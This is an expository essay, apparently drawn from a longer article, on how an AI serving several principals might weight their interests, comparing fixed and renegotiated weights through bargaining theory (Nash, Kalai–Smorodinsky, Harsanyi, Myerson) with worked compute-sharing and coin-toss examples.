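# Fixed or renegotiated weights for an AI that serves several principals

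## How an AI's weights on its principals are set, and what can change afterwards

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts for several parties at once has to trade their interests off against one another. Economists call each party a principal, meaning a person, firm or state on whose behalf someone or something else acts. Critch and Russell (2017) give examples in *Servant of Many Masters*: a family might share a team of household robots, several companies might jointly run one web security system, and two states might deploy a single powerful AI together instead of racing to build their own. The AI will eventually face a choice that suits one principal and not another, so its design has to settle how much each principal counts.

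The standard way to balance the interests of several principals is to give each principal a weight. The designers express each principal's interests as a number, multiply it by the principal's weight, and have the AI maximise the total. The weights add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. The designers can fix the weights at deployment or have the AI recalculate them whenever circumstances change. The choice matters because an AI may run for years, while its principals grow richer or poorer and learn things they did not know at the start.

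Developers already combine many people's preferences in one system, mostly without stating any weights. In the usual method of training on human feedback, annotators compare pairs of answers and the developer fits a single scoring model to all their comparisons. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) classes that scoring model as a rule for aggregating preferences, subject to the same impossibility theorems as voting. With the common fitting method, the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers the annotators compared. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) instead describes explicit bargaining, in which AI agents mediate supply contracts, radio spectrum allocation and legal disputes by proposing a division that each stakeholder may accept or refuse.

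### Utility and the feasible set

Suppose two principals, A and B, jointly own an AI and want different things from it. A principal's utility for an outcome is a number that measures how much it likes that outcome, and is worked out from its choices between gambles. On a scale where A's worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1, an outcome has utility 0.7 if A is indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the best outcome and a 30 percent chance of the worst.

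The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Nash (1950) pointed out in *The Bargaining Problem* that multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change the preferences it describes. So a utility of 0.7 for A and 0.7 for B are not equal amounts of anything. This causes a good deal of trouble later, because a weighted sum adds the two.

Now suppose the AI controls one unit of compute (processor time, say) and has to divide it. A receives a share x and B receives the rest, 1 − x. Each principal's utility is the square root of its share:

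u_A = √x,  u_B = √(1 − x)

The square root gives each principal diminishing returns. The first quarter of the unit raises a principal's utility from 0 to 0.5, and the other three quarters raise it from 0.5 to 1. The square root also makes each principal risk-averse, preferring half the unit for certain (utility 0.707) to a coin toss for the whole unit (expected utility 0.5).

The feasible set contains every combination of utilities that the AI could bring about. In a plot with A's utility on one axis and B's on the other, the combinations that use all the compute form a quarter of a circle, because the squares of the two utilities add up to 1. Everything between that arc and the axes is also feasible, since the AI can waste some compute or toss a coin between two divisions. Coin tosses are also why theorists assume that the feasible set is convex, meaning it has no dents. *Cooperative Game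 Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives the example of a couple who cannot agree on whether to go to the park or the cinema and can always let a coin or the weather decide.

An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no principal can do better without another doing worse. Here, the Pareto-optimal outcomes are the points on the arc. A division that leaves compute idle is not Pareto-optimal, because the AI could give the idle compute to one principal without making any other worse off.

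The disagreement point is the pair of utilities that A and B would get if they failed to agree. Each principal's utility in that pair is its fallback, written d_A for A and d_B for B. In the compute example both fallbacks are 0, because without an agreement the AI stays off and nobody gets anything. For two states, the fallback might be what each would get from building its own AI in a hurry. Kıbrıs stresses that an agreement needs everyone's consent, while any single principal can bring about the disagreement point by walking away. A principal therefore has no reason to accept less than its fallback.

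### From weights to outcomes

With weights w_A and w_B, the AI picks the feasible outcome that maximises

w_A·u_A + w_B·u_B

Every Pareto-optimal outcome is the answer to this problem for some choice of weights. The reason is geometric. Because the feasible set has no dents, a straight line can touch it at any point of its outer edge without cutting into it, and the tilt of that line gives the ratio of the weights. Critch and Russell prove the same thing for whole policies, meaning complete instructions for what the AI should do after anything it might observe. (For principals who share the same beliefs, the result goes back to a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi.)

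In the compute example the AI's best division has a simple form. It moves compute towards A until a little more would add as much to A's weighted utility as it takes from B's, which happens at

x = w_A² / (w_A² + w_B²)

Equal weights give each principal half the compute. A weight of 0.6 gives principal A about 69 percent, and a weight of 0.8 gives it about 94 percent, so modest differences in weight produce large differences in the compute each principal receives.

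Pareto-optimality alone therefore requires the designers to use some set of weights but doesn't determine which. *Gains from trade*, a forum post, describes an attempt at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to find a single right way to resolve negotiations. The participants thought it was obvious that everyone should maximise a weighted sum, but then found something wrong with every way of choosing the weights.

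### Two bargaining rules

One way to choose is to use a bargaining rule, a formula from bargaining theory that takes a feasible set and a disagreement point and returns one outcome. Kıbrıs notes that such a rule can be used either to predict what hard-headed negotiators will end up with or to recommend an outcome, as an arbitrator would. An AI that applies a bargaining rule on behalf of its owners is acting as an arbitrator, so it needs a rule they would accept as fair or at least reasonable.

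The best-known is the Nash rule. It selects the outcome that maximises the product of the principals' gains over their fallbacks:

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

Nash set out conditions that a reasonable settlement ought to meet and proved that only the product formula meets them all. The settlement should be Pareto-optimal, treat the two parties alike when their situations are alike, and not depend on the arbitrary scale of anyone's utility. If the set of options shrinks but still includes the settlement, the settlement should not change. This last condition has drawn criticism since the 1950s. Nash argued that two people who would settle on an outcome with many options open should also be willing to rule out some of the others beforehand. A critic can reply that the options a principal gives up were part of its case for the deal it got.

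Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the disputed condition. Their rule looks at the most each principal could hope for while the other still gets its fallback. Call these best hopes a_A and a_B. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both principals the same fraction of their largest possible gain, and makes that fraction as big as it can be:

(u_A − d_A) / (a_A − d_A) = (u_B − d_B) / (a_B − d_B)

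The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution replaces Nash's last condition with one about adding options. If new options don't improve the best outcome one principal could hope for, they should not leave the other principal worse off. The Nash rule can violate this condition.

In the compute example the two rules agree. The product √x × √(1 − x) peaks at an even split, and since each principal could at best hope for a utility of 1, equal fractions also mean an even split. Each gets half the compute and a utility of 0.707. (Kıbrıs works through a case with the same geometry, in which the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff.)

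Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, proved a limit on how far apart the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes can be in a two-party problem. When each party's utility is scaled so that its fallback is 0 and the best it could hope for is 1, the distance between the outcomes is never more than about 0.372. In the worst case, B can get its best outcome while A still gets half of what it could. The Nash rule chooses that option, with utilities of 0.5 for A and 1 for B, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives two thirds to each. Steinerberger suggests that Kalai–Smorodinsky gives B's advantage no weight and Nash perhaps gives it too much, and he mentions some experimental evidence that people lean towards the more equal answer. The bound is somewhat reassuring, but the choice of rule can still matter to a principal, since B's utility in this case is 1 under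 Nash but only two thirds under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

Both rules depend only on the feasible set and the disagreement point. Kıbrıs notes that critics have objected to this, because two negotiations that share these get the same answer even if they differ in every other respect. A principal's fallback counts the same whether the principal got it by luck, by honest work or at the other's expense. The rules also assume that the AI knows everyone's true utilities, which is a strong assumption because under the Nash rule a principal gains by pretending to be less cautious about risk than it is.

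### The weights behind a bargain

A bargaining rule returns an outcome and an AI of the kind described above runs on weights, so there has to be a way from one to the other. The implied weights of a bargain are the weights for which its outcome also maximises the weighted sum. For the Nash rule they have a simple formula. Each principal's weight is inversely proportional to its gain:

w_i ∝ 1 / (u_i − d_i)

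Nash's proof already contains the argument that the Nash outcome also maximises a weighted sum of the principals' utilities. If we measure each principal's gain in units of its gain at the Nash outcome, that outcome becomes the point (1, 1), with a product of 1. If some other feasible point had gains adding up to more than 2, a small step from (1, 1) straight towards it would raise the product above 1. The step would be feasible because the feasible set is convex, and this would contradict the choice of (1, 1) as the point with the largest product. So (1, 1) also has the largest sum. Dividing each gain by its size at the Nash outcome is the same as giving it the weight 1/(u_i − d_i), up to a common factor that makes the weights add up to 1. Subtracting the fallbacks shifts every total by the same amount, so it does not affect which outcome has the largest total.

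In the compute example, both gains are 0.707, so both implied weights are one half. An AI told to use equal weights would divide the compute the same way as an AI told to apply either bargaining rule.

At the Nash outcome the weighted gains are also equal, since each weight is inversely proportional to the gain it multiplies. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, turned this into the principle that an outcome is acceptable only if some scaling of the utilities makes it both efficient and equitable. Matveenko, in *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights*, proves that if the fallbacks are at 0 and the frontier is smoothly curved, only the Nash outcome meets this condition.

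The principal who gains less gets the larger weight, largely because of the units in which utility is measured. Suppose A reports its utility as 2√x instead of √x, which describes the same preferences. The Nash rule still divides the compute evenly, but A's gain is now 1.414 and B's is 0.707, so the implied weights become one third for A and two thirds for B. As Shapley observed, such weights are like exchange rates between currencies. A weight of one third does not mean that A matters half as much as B. A promise to keep the weights fixed therefore means something only if the utility scales stay fixed too.

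The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has no equally simple formula in terms of gains. Its implied weights come from the slope of the frontier at the chosen outcome. If B loses two units of utility for each unit A gains along the frontier, A's weight must be twice B's. The rules differ if we change the example so that A's utility is its share x, while B's is still the square root of its own share. B is then the more cautious of the two.

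| How the AI divides the compute | A's share | A's utility | B's utility | Weight on A | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Nash rule | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.577 | 0.464 | 0.536 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky rule | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.447 | 0.553 |

Equal weights leave B worst off here, although they sound the most even-handed. They don't take into account the best outcome either side could hope for or what either could fall back on.

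Weights do not always carry all the information in a bargain. In Steinerberger's worst case, part of the frontier is a straight line, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes both lie on it. Weights of two thirds on A and one third on B give the same total, two thirds, at every point of that line, so an AI that knew only those weights would have no reason to prefer one outcome to the other. Straight frontiers can also make the AI's behaviour change abruptly. Steinerberger discusses a problem in which A can have its best possible outcome while B gets a small amount, say 0.01, and the rest of the frontier runs nearly straight from there to B's best outcome. Equal weights then give A its best outcome, but lowering A's weight to 0.49 gives B everything. Both bargaining rules stay close to an even division. With a smoothly curved frontier, as in the compute example, each pair of weights leads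 to a single outcome, and small changes in the weights have small effects.

### What can change after deployment

Nash's model does not represent time. The two parties settle once, given one feasible set and one disagreement point, whereas an AI may run for years. Critch and Russell observe that principals usually continue to exist in the environment where their AI operates, and they leave the case where the principals keep some control over it to future work.

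Three things can change after the weights are set. The first is the principals' fallbacks. A might build its own data centre, for example, and then it would no longer be left with nothing if it walked away. The second is the feasible set, which grows if the AI gets a second unit of compute and shrinks if a new law forbids some use of compute. The third is information. The AI or its owners may learn that one of B's projects was never going to work, even though the hardware and everyone's fallbacks have stayed the same.

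New information is a special case because a policy can allow for it in advance. Critch and Russell show that when principals hold different beliefs about what the AI will observe, a Pareto-optimal policy shifts their weights as the observations come in. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent that does this. The shifts follow a formula that the principals accepted at the start, so they don't require renegotiation.

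A judgement about a policy may depend on when someone makes it. Economists call a judgement ex ante if it comes before an uncertainty resolves and ex post if it comes afterwards. Suppose the compute comes in one block that the AI cannot split, and A and B agree to toss a coin for it. Each has an expected utility of 0.5 ex ante, but ex post one has 1 and the other has 0. Nash accepted that such a coin toss could be a fair bargain, but the loser may no longer think so after the toss.

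A plan is time-consistent if it is judged best today and will still be judged best when the time comes to carry it out. If the AI plans to give A the whole block in January and B the whole block in February, the plan is time-consistent only if giving B the block is still the best choice in February. A single decision-maker makes time-consistent plans if its utility function stays the same and it updates its beliefs in the standard way. Richard Bellman's principle of optimality states that the rest of a best plan is the best plan for the time that remains.

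In the original compute example, where both fallbacks are 0, the AI can start with a weight of one half on each principal, whichever policy its owners choose for later changes. Under fixed weights, the owners set the weights at deployment and the AI never changes them. Under re-derived weights, the AI recomputes them from a bargaining rule whenever the fallbacks or the feasible set change. Under threshold adjustment, the AI keeps the old weights until some principal would do better by leaving, then raises that principal's weight just enough for the principal to stay.

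## The case for setting the weights once

The main argument for fixed weights is that the principals can all expect to do worse if they wait to set the weights until they know their circumstances. An example with a single coin toss shows this.

Suppose A and B own an AI that will soon have time for one job, which it can divide between them in any proportion. The job's value to each depends on something neither can predict yet, represented here by a coin toss. On heads, the whole job is worth 10 to A or 1 to B. On tails, it is worth 1 to A or 10 to B. The value each receives is proportional to their share of the job, and each has a fallback of 0 if they can't agree.

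An AI with fixed equal weights gives the whole job to whoever values it at 10, so each principal expects a utility of 5 before the toss. An AI that applies the Nash rule after the toss splits the job equally, whichever way the coin lands. If A's share on heads is s, the product of the gains is 10s × (1 − s), which is largest when s is one half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the same split, since half the job gives each principal half of their maximum gain.

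| | Utilities on heads (A, B) | Utilities on tails (A, B) | Expected utilities (A, B) | Ratio of weights, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 5, 5 | 1:1 throughout |
| Either bargaining rule, after the toss | 5, 0.5 | 0.5, 5 | 2.75, 2.75 | 1:10 on heads, 10:1 on tails |

The implied weights are inversely proportional to the gains, so they switch depending on how the coin lands, and each principal gets the least weight when it would benefit most from the job.

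Both principals do better under the fixed weights, and showing this doesn't require comparing A's utility with B's. If A's utility scale were twice as large, A would expect 10 under the fixed weights and 5.5 under renegotiated ones, so it would still prefer the fixed weights. The loss under renegotiation comes from when the bargaining rules are applied, not from the rules themselves. If they are applied once, before the toss, to all the pairs of expected utilities that a plan could produce, both rules select 5 for each principal. After the toss, A can no longer offer B the whole job on tails in return for the whole job on heads.

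The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong made this argument in 2010. In his example, two players know that one of them will be offered an aircraft carrier, but not which one. If they wait to find out and then use the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, each has a one in four chance of getting it. If they agree beforehand that whoever gets the offer may take it, each has a one in two chance. Armstrong concluded that parties who don't yet know what they will be bargaining over should fix an exchange rate between their utilities and maximise the resulting sum every time.

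### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi had published a more general argument for a weighted sum in 1955. It rests on three assumptions:

- Each principal's preferences over gambles satisfy the expected-utility axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.
- The AI's own ranking of gambles satisfies the same axioms.
- If every principal is indifferent between two options, so is the AI. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

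The expected-utility axioms require a ranking that covers every pair of gambles and has no cycles. They also require independence and continuity. Independence means that if one gamble is better than another, it stays better when we mix each with the same third gamble in the same proportion. Continuity means that if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse.

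Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states the theorem for artificial agents that serve several principals, such as a household robot working for a married couple. If the three assumptions hold, the AI's valuation of any gamble must have the form

V = c + w_A·V_A + w_B·V_B

where V_A and V_B are the principals' expected utilities and c is a constant that makes no difference to any choice.

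Pareto indifference requires the AI to value two gambles equally if they give A the same expected utility and B the same expected utility. Its valuation can therefore depend only on the pair of expected utilities. Suppose the AI assigns a value of 0 when both principals get 0, 3 when A gets 1 and B gets 0, and 2 when A gets 0 and B gets 1. A fair coin toss between the last two outcomes gives each principal an expected utility of 0.5. Since the AI values gambles by their expectation, the toss must be worth 2.5. Other mixtures fix the values of other pairs in the same way, and all of them fit the formula 3·V_A + 2·V_B. Dividing by 5 makes the weights sum to 1, giving 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Any nonlinear formula, such as a product, would give the wrong value to some mixture.

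The Nash rule ranks options by a product of utilities, which violates the expected-utility axioms in the coin example. On heads, giving the whole job to A yields a product of 10 × 0 = 0, and giving it all to B yields 0 × 1 = 0. A 50–50 lottery between the two gives expected utilities of 5 and 0.5, whose product is 2.5. An AI that ranks options by this product therefore strictly prefers the lottery to either outcome, even though it ranks the two outcomes equally, and the independence axiom rules this out. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, finds that neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can be read as choosing the best option under the expected-utility axioms.

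One could defend the product's answer here on the grounds that a coin toss is fairer than giving the job to A. The economist Peter Diamond raised a similar objection to Harsanyi in 1967. I don't think the axioms alone can settle the matter, because someone who values the toss itself will reject the independence axiom for the AI.

Pareto indifference by itself allows weights of any sign. Pitis deliberately allows this so that an AI could count a sociopath's wishes negatively. The joint owners of an AI would presumably want more protection. Mongin and Pivato note in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that every weight is positive under a stronger condition, which requires the AI to prefer an option if one principal prefers it and no other principal objects.

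Pitis also points out that the same weights must apply in every state of the world and under every policy. The theorem gives a single pair of weights for all gambles, including gambles over which state will occur. Splitting the job is among the AI's best options on heads only if the weights are 1:10, and on tails only if they are 10:1. Both splits therefore can't be among the best options under a single ranking that meets Harsanyi's assumptions. What a principal receives may still vary a great deal under fixed weights. If the weights are equal, A gets the whole job on heads and none on tails.

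### The geometric version

An owner may not care whether the AI's ranking satisfies any axioms. The forum post *A fungibility theorem* restates Armstrong's argument without such axioms, assuming only that the principals want higher expected utility and that the AI can choose at random between policies on its first day.

Random mixing keeps the set of expected utilities free of dents, so any Pareto-optimal policy, like any Pareto-optimal outcome, maximises w_A·V_A + w_B·V_B for some weights that are not negative. For the coin example, this total separates into two parts:

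½ × (weighted total on heads) + ½ × (weighted total on tails)

Suppose a policy maximises the whole sum but picks an option on heads whose weighted total is 1 lower than it could be. Switching to the better option on heads, and leaving tails alone, would raise the whole sum by one half, which contradicts the assumption. So a Pareto-optimal policy must maximise the same weighted sum on heads as on tails. The converse holds if both weights are positive. A policy that maximises one weighted sum in every state is then Pareto-optimal, because any policy that was better for one principal and no worse for the other would have a higher total.

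The same reasoning covers changes in fallbacks. In the compute example, where each principal's utility is the square root of its share, suppose that one of the two, with equal probability, will build a data centre that raises its fallback from 0 to 0.6. If the AI then reapplies the Nash rule, the principal with the data centre gets about 76 percent of the compute and a utility of 0.873, and the other gets 0.488. Before they know who will build it, each expects 0.680. Fixed equal weights would give each of them 0.707 for certain, which is more than the new fallback, so neither would have a reason to leave. Reapplying the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule instead of Nash gives each an expected 0.686, which is still less than under fixed weights. Renegotiation does worse because both principals are risk-averse and it exposes them to an avoidable gamble over compute.

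The loss in this case is only about 4 percent, compared with 45 percent in the coin example. Renegotiation is most wasteful when the AI's help is worth far more to a principal in some circumstances than in others.

Wei Dai and other commenters on the post objected that a rule can pick a Pareto-optimal outcome from every set of options and still need different weights for each set, as the Nash rule does, so Pareto-optimality in each situation doesn't commit anyone to fixed weights. The reply is that a rule with shifting weights can leave all the principals worse off by the expectations they hold before they know which situation they will face. The commenters also observed that the answer then depends on whose expectations are used, and from when. A policy that looks Pareto-optimal today may not have looked so yesterday, and the post leaves open which day's beliefs should count. For a jointly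 owned AI, the day of deployment is the natural choice because that is when the principals agree, although some would say that fairness should take into account what they learn afterwards.

Armstrong added that an AI with constant weights can still go wrong if it applies them to each decision separately. A right shoe is worth more to someone who already has the left one, so an AI that hands out the two shoes in unrelated decisions could divide them badly. The AI has to multiply each principal's utility for the whole course of events by that principal's weight.

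### Settling before or after the uncertainty resolves

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, worked out which rules avoid this timing problem. He considered any rule F that picks one outcome from each convex feasible set. Let H and T be the feasible sets on heads and tails, respectively. Let M be the set of expected utilities the principals could get from plans made before the toss, so that every point in M is an average of a point in H and a point in T.

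Linearity requires that

F(M) = ½F(H) + ½F(T)

and likewise for any other odds. In words, every principal expects the same whether the rule operates before the toss or after it. Myerson proved that a linear rule that always picks Pareto-optimal outcomes must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum with the same weights for every feasible set. In the coin example, both bargaining rules fail the test, because F(M) gives each principal 5 and the right-hand side gives each 2.75.

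Concavity is a weaker condition, requiring only that no principal expects less from settling before the toss than after it. Myerson combined it with Pareto-optimality and with Nash's condition that removing unchosen options should not change the outcome. Only utilitarian and egalitarian rules meet all three conditions. Egalitarian rules give the principals equal gains on some fixed scale and make those gains as large as possible.

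Egalitarian rules satisfy concavity because nobody loses by settling early, but they are little help to someone who wants to renegotiate, since settling late can lose the principals even more than under the Nash rule. On heads, an egalitarian AI would equalise the gains by giving B ten elevenths of the job, and each principal would get about 0.91. On tails the shares are reversed. The same rule used before the toss gives each of them 5.

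The Nash rule satisfies Nash's own condition and is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, so it must violate concavity somewhere. For example, suppose we move the job worth 10 to A or 1 to B to tails and put Steinerberger's worst case on heads, where B can have its best outcome, worth 1, while A still gets 0.5. Applying the Nash rule before the toss rather than after it gives A nearly all of the job on tails. This raises A's expected utility from 2.75 to about 5.13 but lowers B's from 0.75 to about 0.51, so B would rather wait.

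Waiting until after the toss wastes nothing in this example, because weights of 1:10 are compatible with both choices the Nash rule then makes. The resulting plan is already Pareto-optimal, and the timing only affects who gets more. Early settlement therefore does not benefit everyone under every rule. The case for fixed weights is that whenever shifting weights produce a plan that is not Pareto-optimal, some plan with constant weights would make at least one principal better off and none worse off.

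### When the principals already know something

So far A and B have known equally little at the start, but in practice a firm usually knows more about its own prospects than its partner does. Economists call this the interim stage, when each party knows its private information but not the other's. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2019) studies contracts that are signed at this stage and whose terms can depend on facts that become public later.

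In one example, a laptop manufacturer and a chip supplier bargain over future profits. The supplier knows whether it will have an old or a new chip ready, and the manufacturer knows whether its other components will be old or new. Each thinks the other is equally likely to have old or new parts. The manufacturer is indifferent to risk, while the supplier's utility is the square root of its payment. The table gives the total profit and what the supplier would receive under three contracts, in millions of dollars.

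| | Old chip, old components | Old chip, new components | New chip, old components | New chip, new components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total profit | 12 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Nash rule applied in each case | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Harsanyi and Selten's solution | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Myerson's solution | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Applying the Nash rule once the facts are public gives the supplier a third of the profit. A supplier with an old chip then faces an even chance of 3 or 4 million, depending on components it knows nothing about. The manufacturer could pay it 3.5 million either way, at no expected cost to itself, and the supplier would prefer that. Myerson's 1984 solution does this. De Clippel and colleagues show that, for almost all bargaining problems with smoothly curved frontiers, a contract that applies the Nash rule to each eventual state is inefficient at the interim stage, because another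 contract would help some party without hurting any, whatever their private information.

The waste in the laptop example is small. A supplier with an old chip would accept a certain $3.48 million or so instead of the gamble, so the insurance is worth around $18,000 to it. The result also doesn't quite prove that the weights must be constant. The slope of the frontier gives the supplier's implied weight relative to the manufacturer's, which is twice the square root of the payment. Under Harsanyi and Selten's solution, this ratio is always 4. Under Myerson's, it is about 3.7 if the chip is old and 4.2 if it is new. Both contracts are efficient at the interim stage. Weights can therefore depend on what a party privately knew when it signed, but letting them change with later news causes inefficiency.

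### Which weights, and on what scale

None of these results determines which weights the owners should choose. The choice matters a lot in the compute example but hardly matters in the coin example, where any weight on A between 1/11 and 10/11 leads to the same plan.

Armstrong accepted that the principals would have to bargain over the exchange rate, and he saw no objection to using the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, because they would bargain only once. In the most defensible version of fixed weights, the principals would probably apply a bargaining rule at deployment to the expected utilities of whole policies, and then keep the implied weights.

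One commenter on *A fungibility theorem* asked what the weights add once the bargaining rule has been used to choose a policy. They add nothing for a single decision, but an AI that makes thousands of decisions needs a way to carry out the agreed policy in each one, and fixed weights let it do so without solving the bargaining problem again. Another commenter suggested that if two people pool their money for lottery tickets, each should be weighted by how much they paid in. Those weights don't depend on the prizes, so a new kind of prize would give neither person grounds to reopen the deal.

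Any such method needs a common scale for the utilities, which Harsanyi's theorem does not provide. Mongin and Pivato regard this as a serious gap in his argument. Harsanyi later proposed choosing the scales so that all the weights are equal, but they object that nothing in the theorem justifies this choice.

A popular remedy, which economists call the relative utilitarian rule, is to rescale each principal's utility so that their worst outcome scores 0 and their best scores 1, and then add the scores. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* derives the rule by replacing Nash's condition about unchosen options with a weak form of linearity and keeping his other three conditions, so the rule does not depend on anyone's choice of units. Pivato (2007) shows in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* that, under certain assumptions about future problems,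 it offers each person the highest expected utility of any rule that does not depend on the choice of units.

The owners would have to rescale once and only once, though, over everything that might happen. If the AI rescaled again after the coin toss, the job would be worth 1 to each principal whichever way the coin landed. Every division would then have the same total, so the AI would no longer have a reason to give the job to the principal who needs it more.

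Other scales reflect different ideas of what a principal is owed. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets several of them as what a principal would pay for something, such as making the decisions itself instead of leaving them to chance. *Gains from trade* proposes measuring each side by how much it would give up to control the other. In its example, a slug-like creature with nothing but a leaf bargains with a civilisation that owns a galaxy. The slug could gain so much from controlling the galaxy that its utility is divided by an enormous number, leaving it almost no weight. The scale reproduces their difference in power, which some owners would consider realistic and others unfair.

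The economist Amartya Sen had a deeper objection to Harsanyi. Utilities that come from choices between gambles reflect attitudes to risk, and Sen argued that nothing in the axioms makes them a measure of welfare. The sum might therefore have no moral significance. Mongin and Pivato think critics often go too far when they conclude that these utilities don't measure welfare, rather than that they might not. The objection is less damaging for the owners of a shared AI than for a moral philosopher, because the owners want a policy that none of them could improve on without hurting another, and the weights can secure that without measuring welfare.

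Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato present a proof that the theorem fails when principals differ in both their beliefs and their utilities. Pitis suggests using the AI's own probabilities for everyone.

Fixed weights can leave ties when the frontier is flat, as in Steinerberger's worst case. Armstrong proposed agreeing on a tie-breaking method along with the weights. The principals could use a bargaining rule for this, since every tied option has the same weighted total and choosing among them wastes nothing. A nearly flat frontier is harder to handle because there are no ties to break, and a small error in measuring one principal's utility can greatly change the AI's choice.

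## The case for working the weights out again when circumstances change

Supporters of renegotiation hold that a bargain is fair only relative to the circumstances in which the parties struck it. Suppose that when A and B deploy their shared AI, A owns a small data centre and B owns nothing, so A's fallback is 0.3 and B's is 0. The Nash rule gives A about 62 percent of the compute, which implies a weight of 0.56 on A. A year later the data centre is obsolete and both fallbacks are 0. Under fixed weights, A keeps its 62 percent for as long as the AI runs, even though each principal would have received half if they had struck the bargain a year later.

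B can complain that the weights have made an accident of timing permanent. B accepted the smaller share because A could do fairly well alone, which is no longer true. A defender of fixed weights could reply that everyone knows data centres go out of date, so a bargain over the whole future would have allowed for it. That is a good reply for changes the principals foresaw. But an AI that runs for decades will probably also meet changes nobody foresaw, and the reply is much weaker for those, because nobody gave them a probability when working out what each policy was worth.

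### How the two bargaining rules respond

The table shows what happens to the principals' utilities after two different changes to the original compute example.

| Circumstances | Fixed equal weights (A, B) | Nash rule (A, B) | Kalai–Smorodinsky rule (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fallbacks at 0 | 0.707, 0.707 | 0.707, 0.707 | 0.707, 0.707 |
| A's fallback rises to 0.3 | 0.707, 0.707 | 0.786, 0.618 | 0.769, 0.639 |
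| B's best attainable utility falls to 0.8 | 0.707, 0.707 | 0.707, 0.707 | 0.781, 0.625 |

When A's fallback rises to 0.3, the Nash rule maximises (u_A − 0.3) × u_B along the arc. The maximum satisfies 2u_A² − 0.3u_A − 1 = 0, so A's utility is 0.786. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the most A can get is still 1, but the most B can get falls to 0.954 because A must keep at least 0.3. This rule gives each principal 67 percent of its largest possible gain. The implied weight on A is 0.56 under Nash and about 0.55 under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

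The last row could describe a new law that bars B from using more than 64 percent of the compute, because the square root of 0.64 is 0.8. B was using only 50 percent, so the Nash outcome is still available and, by Nash's condition about unchosen options, doesn't change. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule lowers B's share to 39 percent, with an implied weight of about 0.56 on A, because the most B could get has fallen.

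People who want the weights to change with circumstances therefore still have to decide which circumstances matter. Here they have to decide whether options a principal never uses should count in its favour, which is the old dispute over Nash's condition.

### The 2010 reply to Armstrong

Armstrong's argument for a constant exchange rate drew this kind of objection as soon as he published it. In the comments on his post, *if you dont know the name of the game just tell*, a reader called Perplexed pointed out that a bargain struck after the coin toss is Pareto-optimal for people who know how the coin landed, so the bargaining rules were not at fault.

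Perplexed then considered the natural defence of fixed weights, that new information may change the AI's tactics but not its standard of fairness. He asked why the standard should be exempt. In his view, people invented fairness to bind together agents with different aims so that they can cooperate. If new information suggests a new bargain, the agents may as well strike one. Otherwise one of them may end up with no reason to cooperate except a promise from "his younger and more ignorant days".

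Another commenter proposed splitting the exchange rate into two factors. One translates A's units of utility into B's and should stay roughly constant. The other measures how much each party counts in a deal, and the parties could bargain over it each time. Armstrong answered that every change in the second factor reduces overall utility, but said he wasn't claiming that humans do or should behave as his theory recommends.

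Armstrong is right about the loss if we measure it by what the principals expected at the start. But Perplexed could accept that loss in return for an arrangement that everyone still has reason to support. The loss is easier to accept when it is small, as in the earlier data centre case, than in the coin example.

The cost argument also gives a principal who arrives later little reason to accept the original weights. A third state that joins in the AI's fifth year had no expectations at deployment and didn't consent to the weights. A and B can't claim that it would have agreed to their weights beforehand, since those weights add up to 1 and leave nothing for anyone else.

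### Sharing out chances

Diamond's objection to Harsanyi gives a different reason to distrust a weighted sum. Suppose the AI can do one indivisible job for either A or B, worth 1 to whichever principal gets it. With equal weights, giving the job to A scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Tossing a fair coin for it also scores 0.5, so the AI has no reason to prefer the toss. With unequal weights, it should give the job to the principal with the larger weight. No choice of weights makes the fair toss strictly best, although many people would say that it is.

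Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped put passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge said that the crew should have drawn lots, which he thought was the fairest method and the only protection against partiality.

Epstein and Segal keep the requirement that the collective ranking should respect unanimous preferences, but they replace the independence axiom with two other conditions:

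- If two options are equally good overall, a lottery with a one-third chance of the first and a two-thirds chance of the second is as good as the same lottery with the chances swapped.
- If two options are equally good overall but the principals disagree about which is better, a fair coin toss between them is better than either.

They prove that the ranking must then follow a quadratic formula. A simple version for two principals whom the AI treats alike is

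W = λ(u_A² + u_B²) + 2·u_A·u_B

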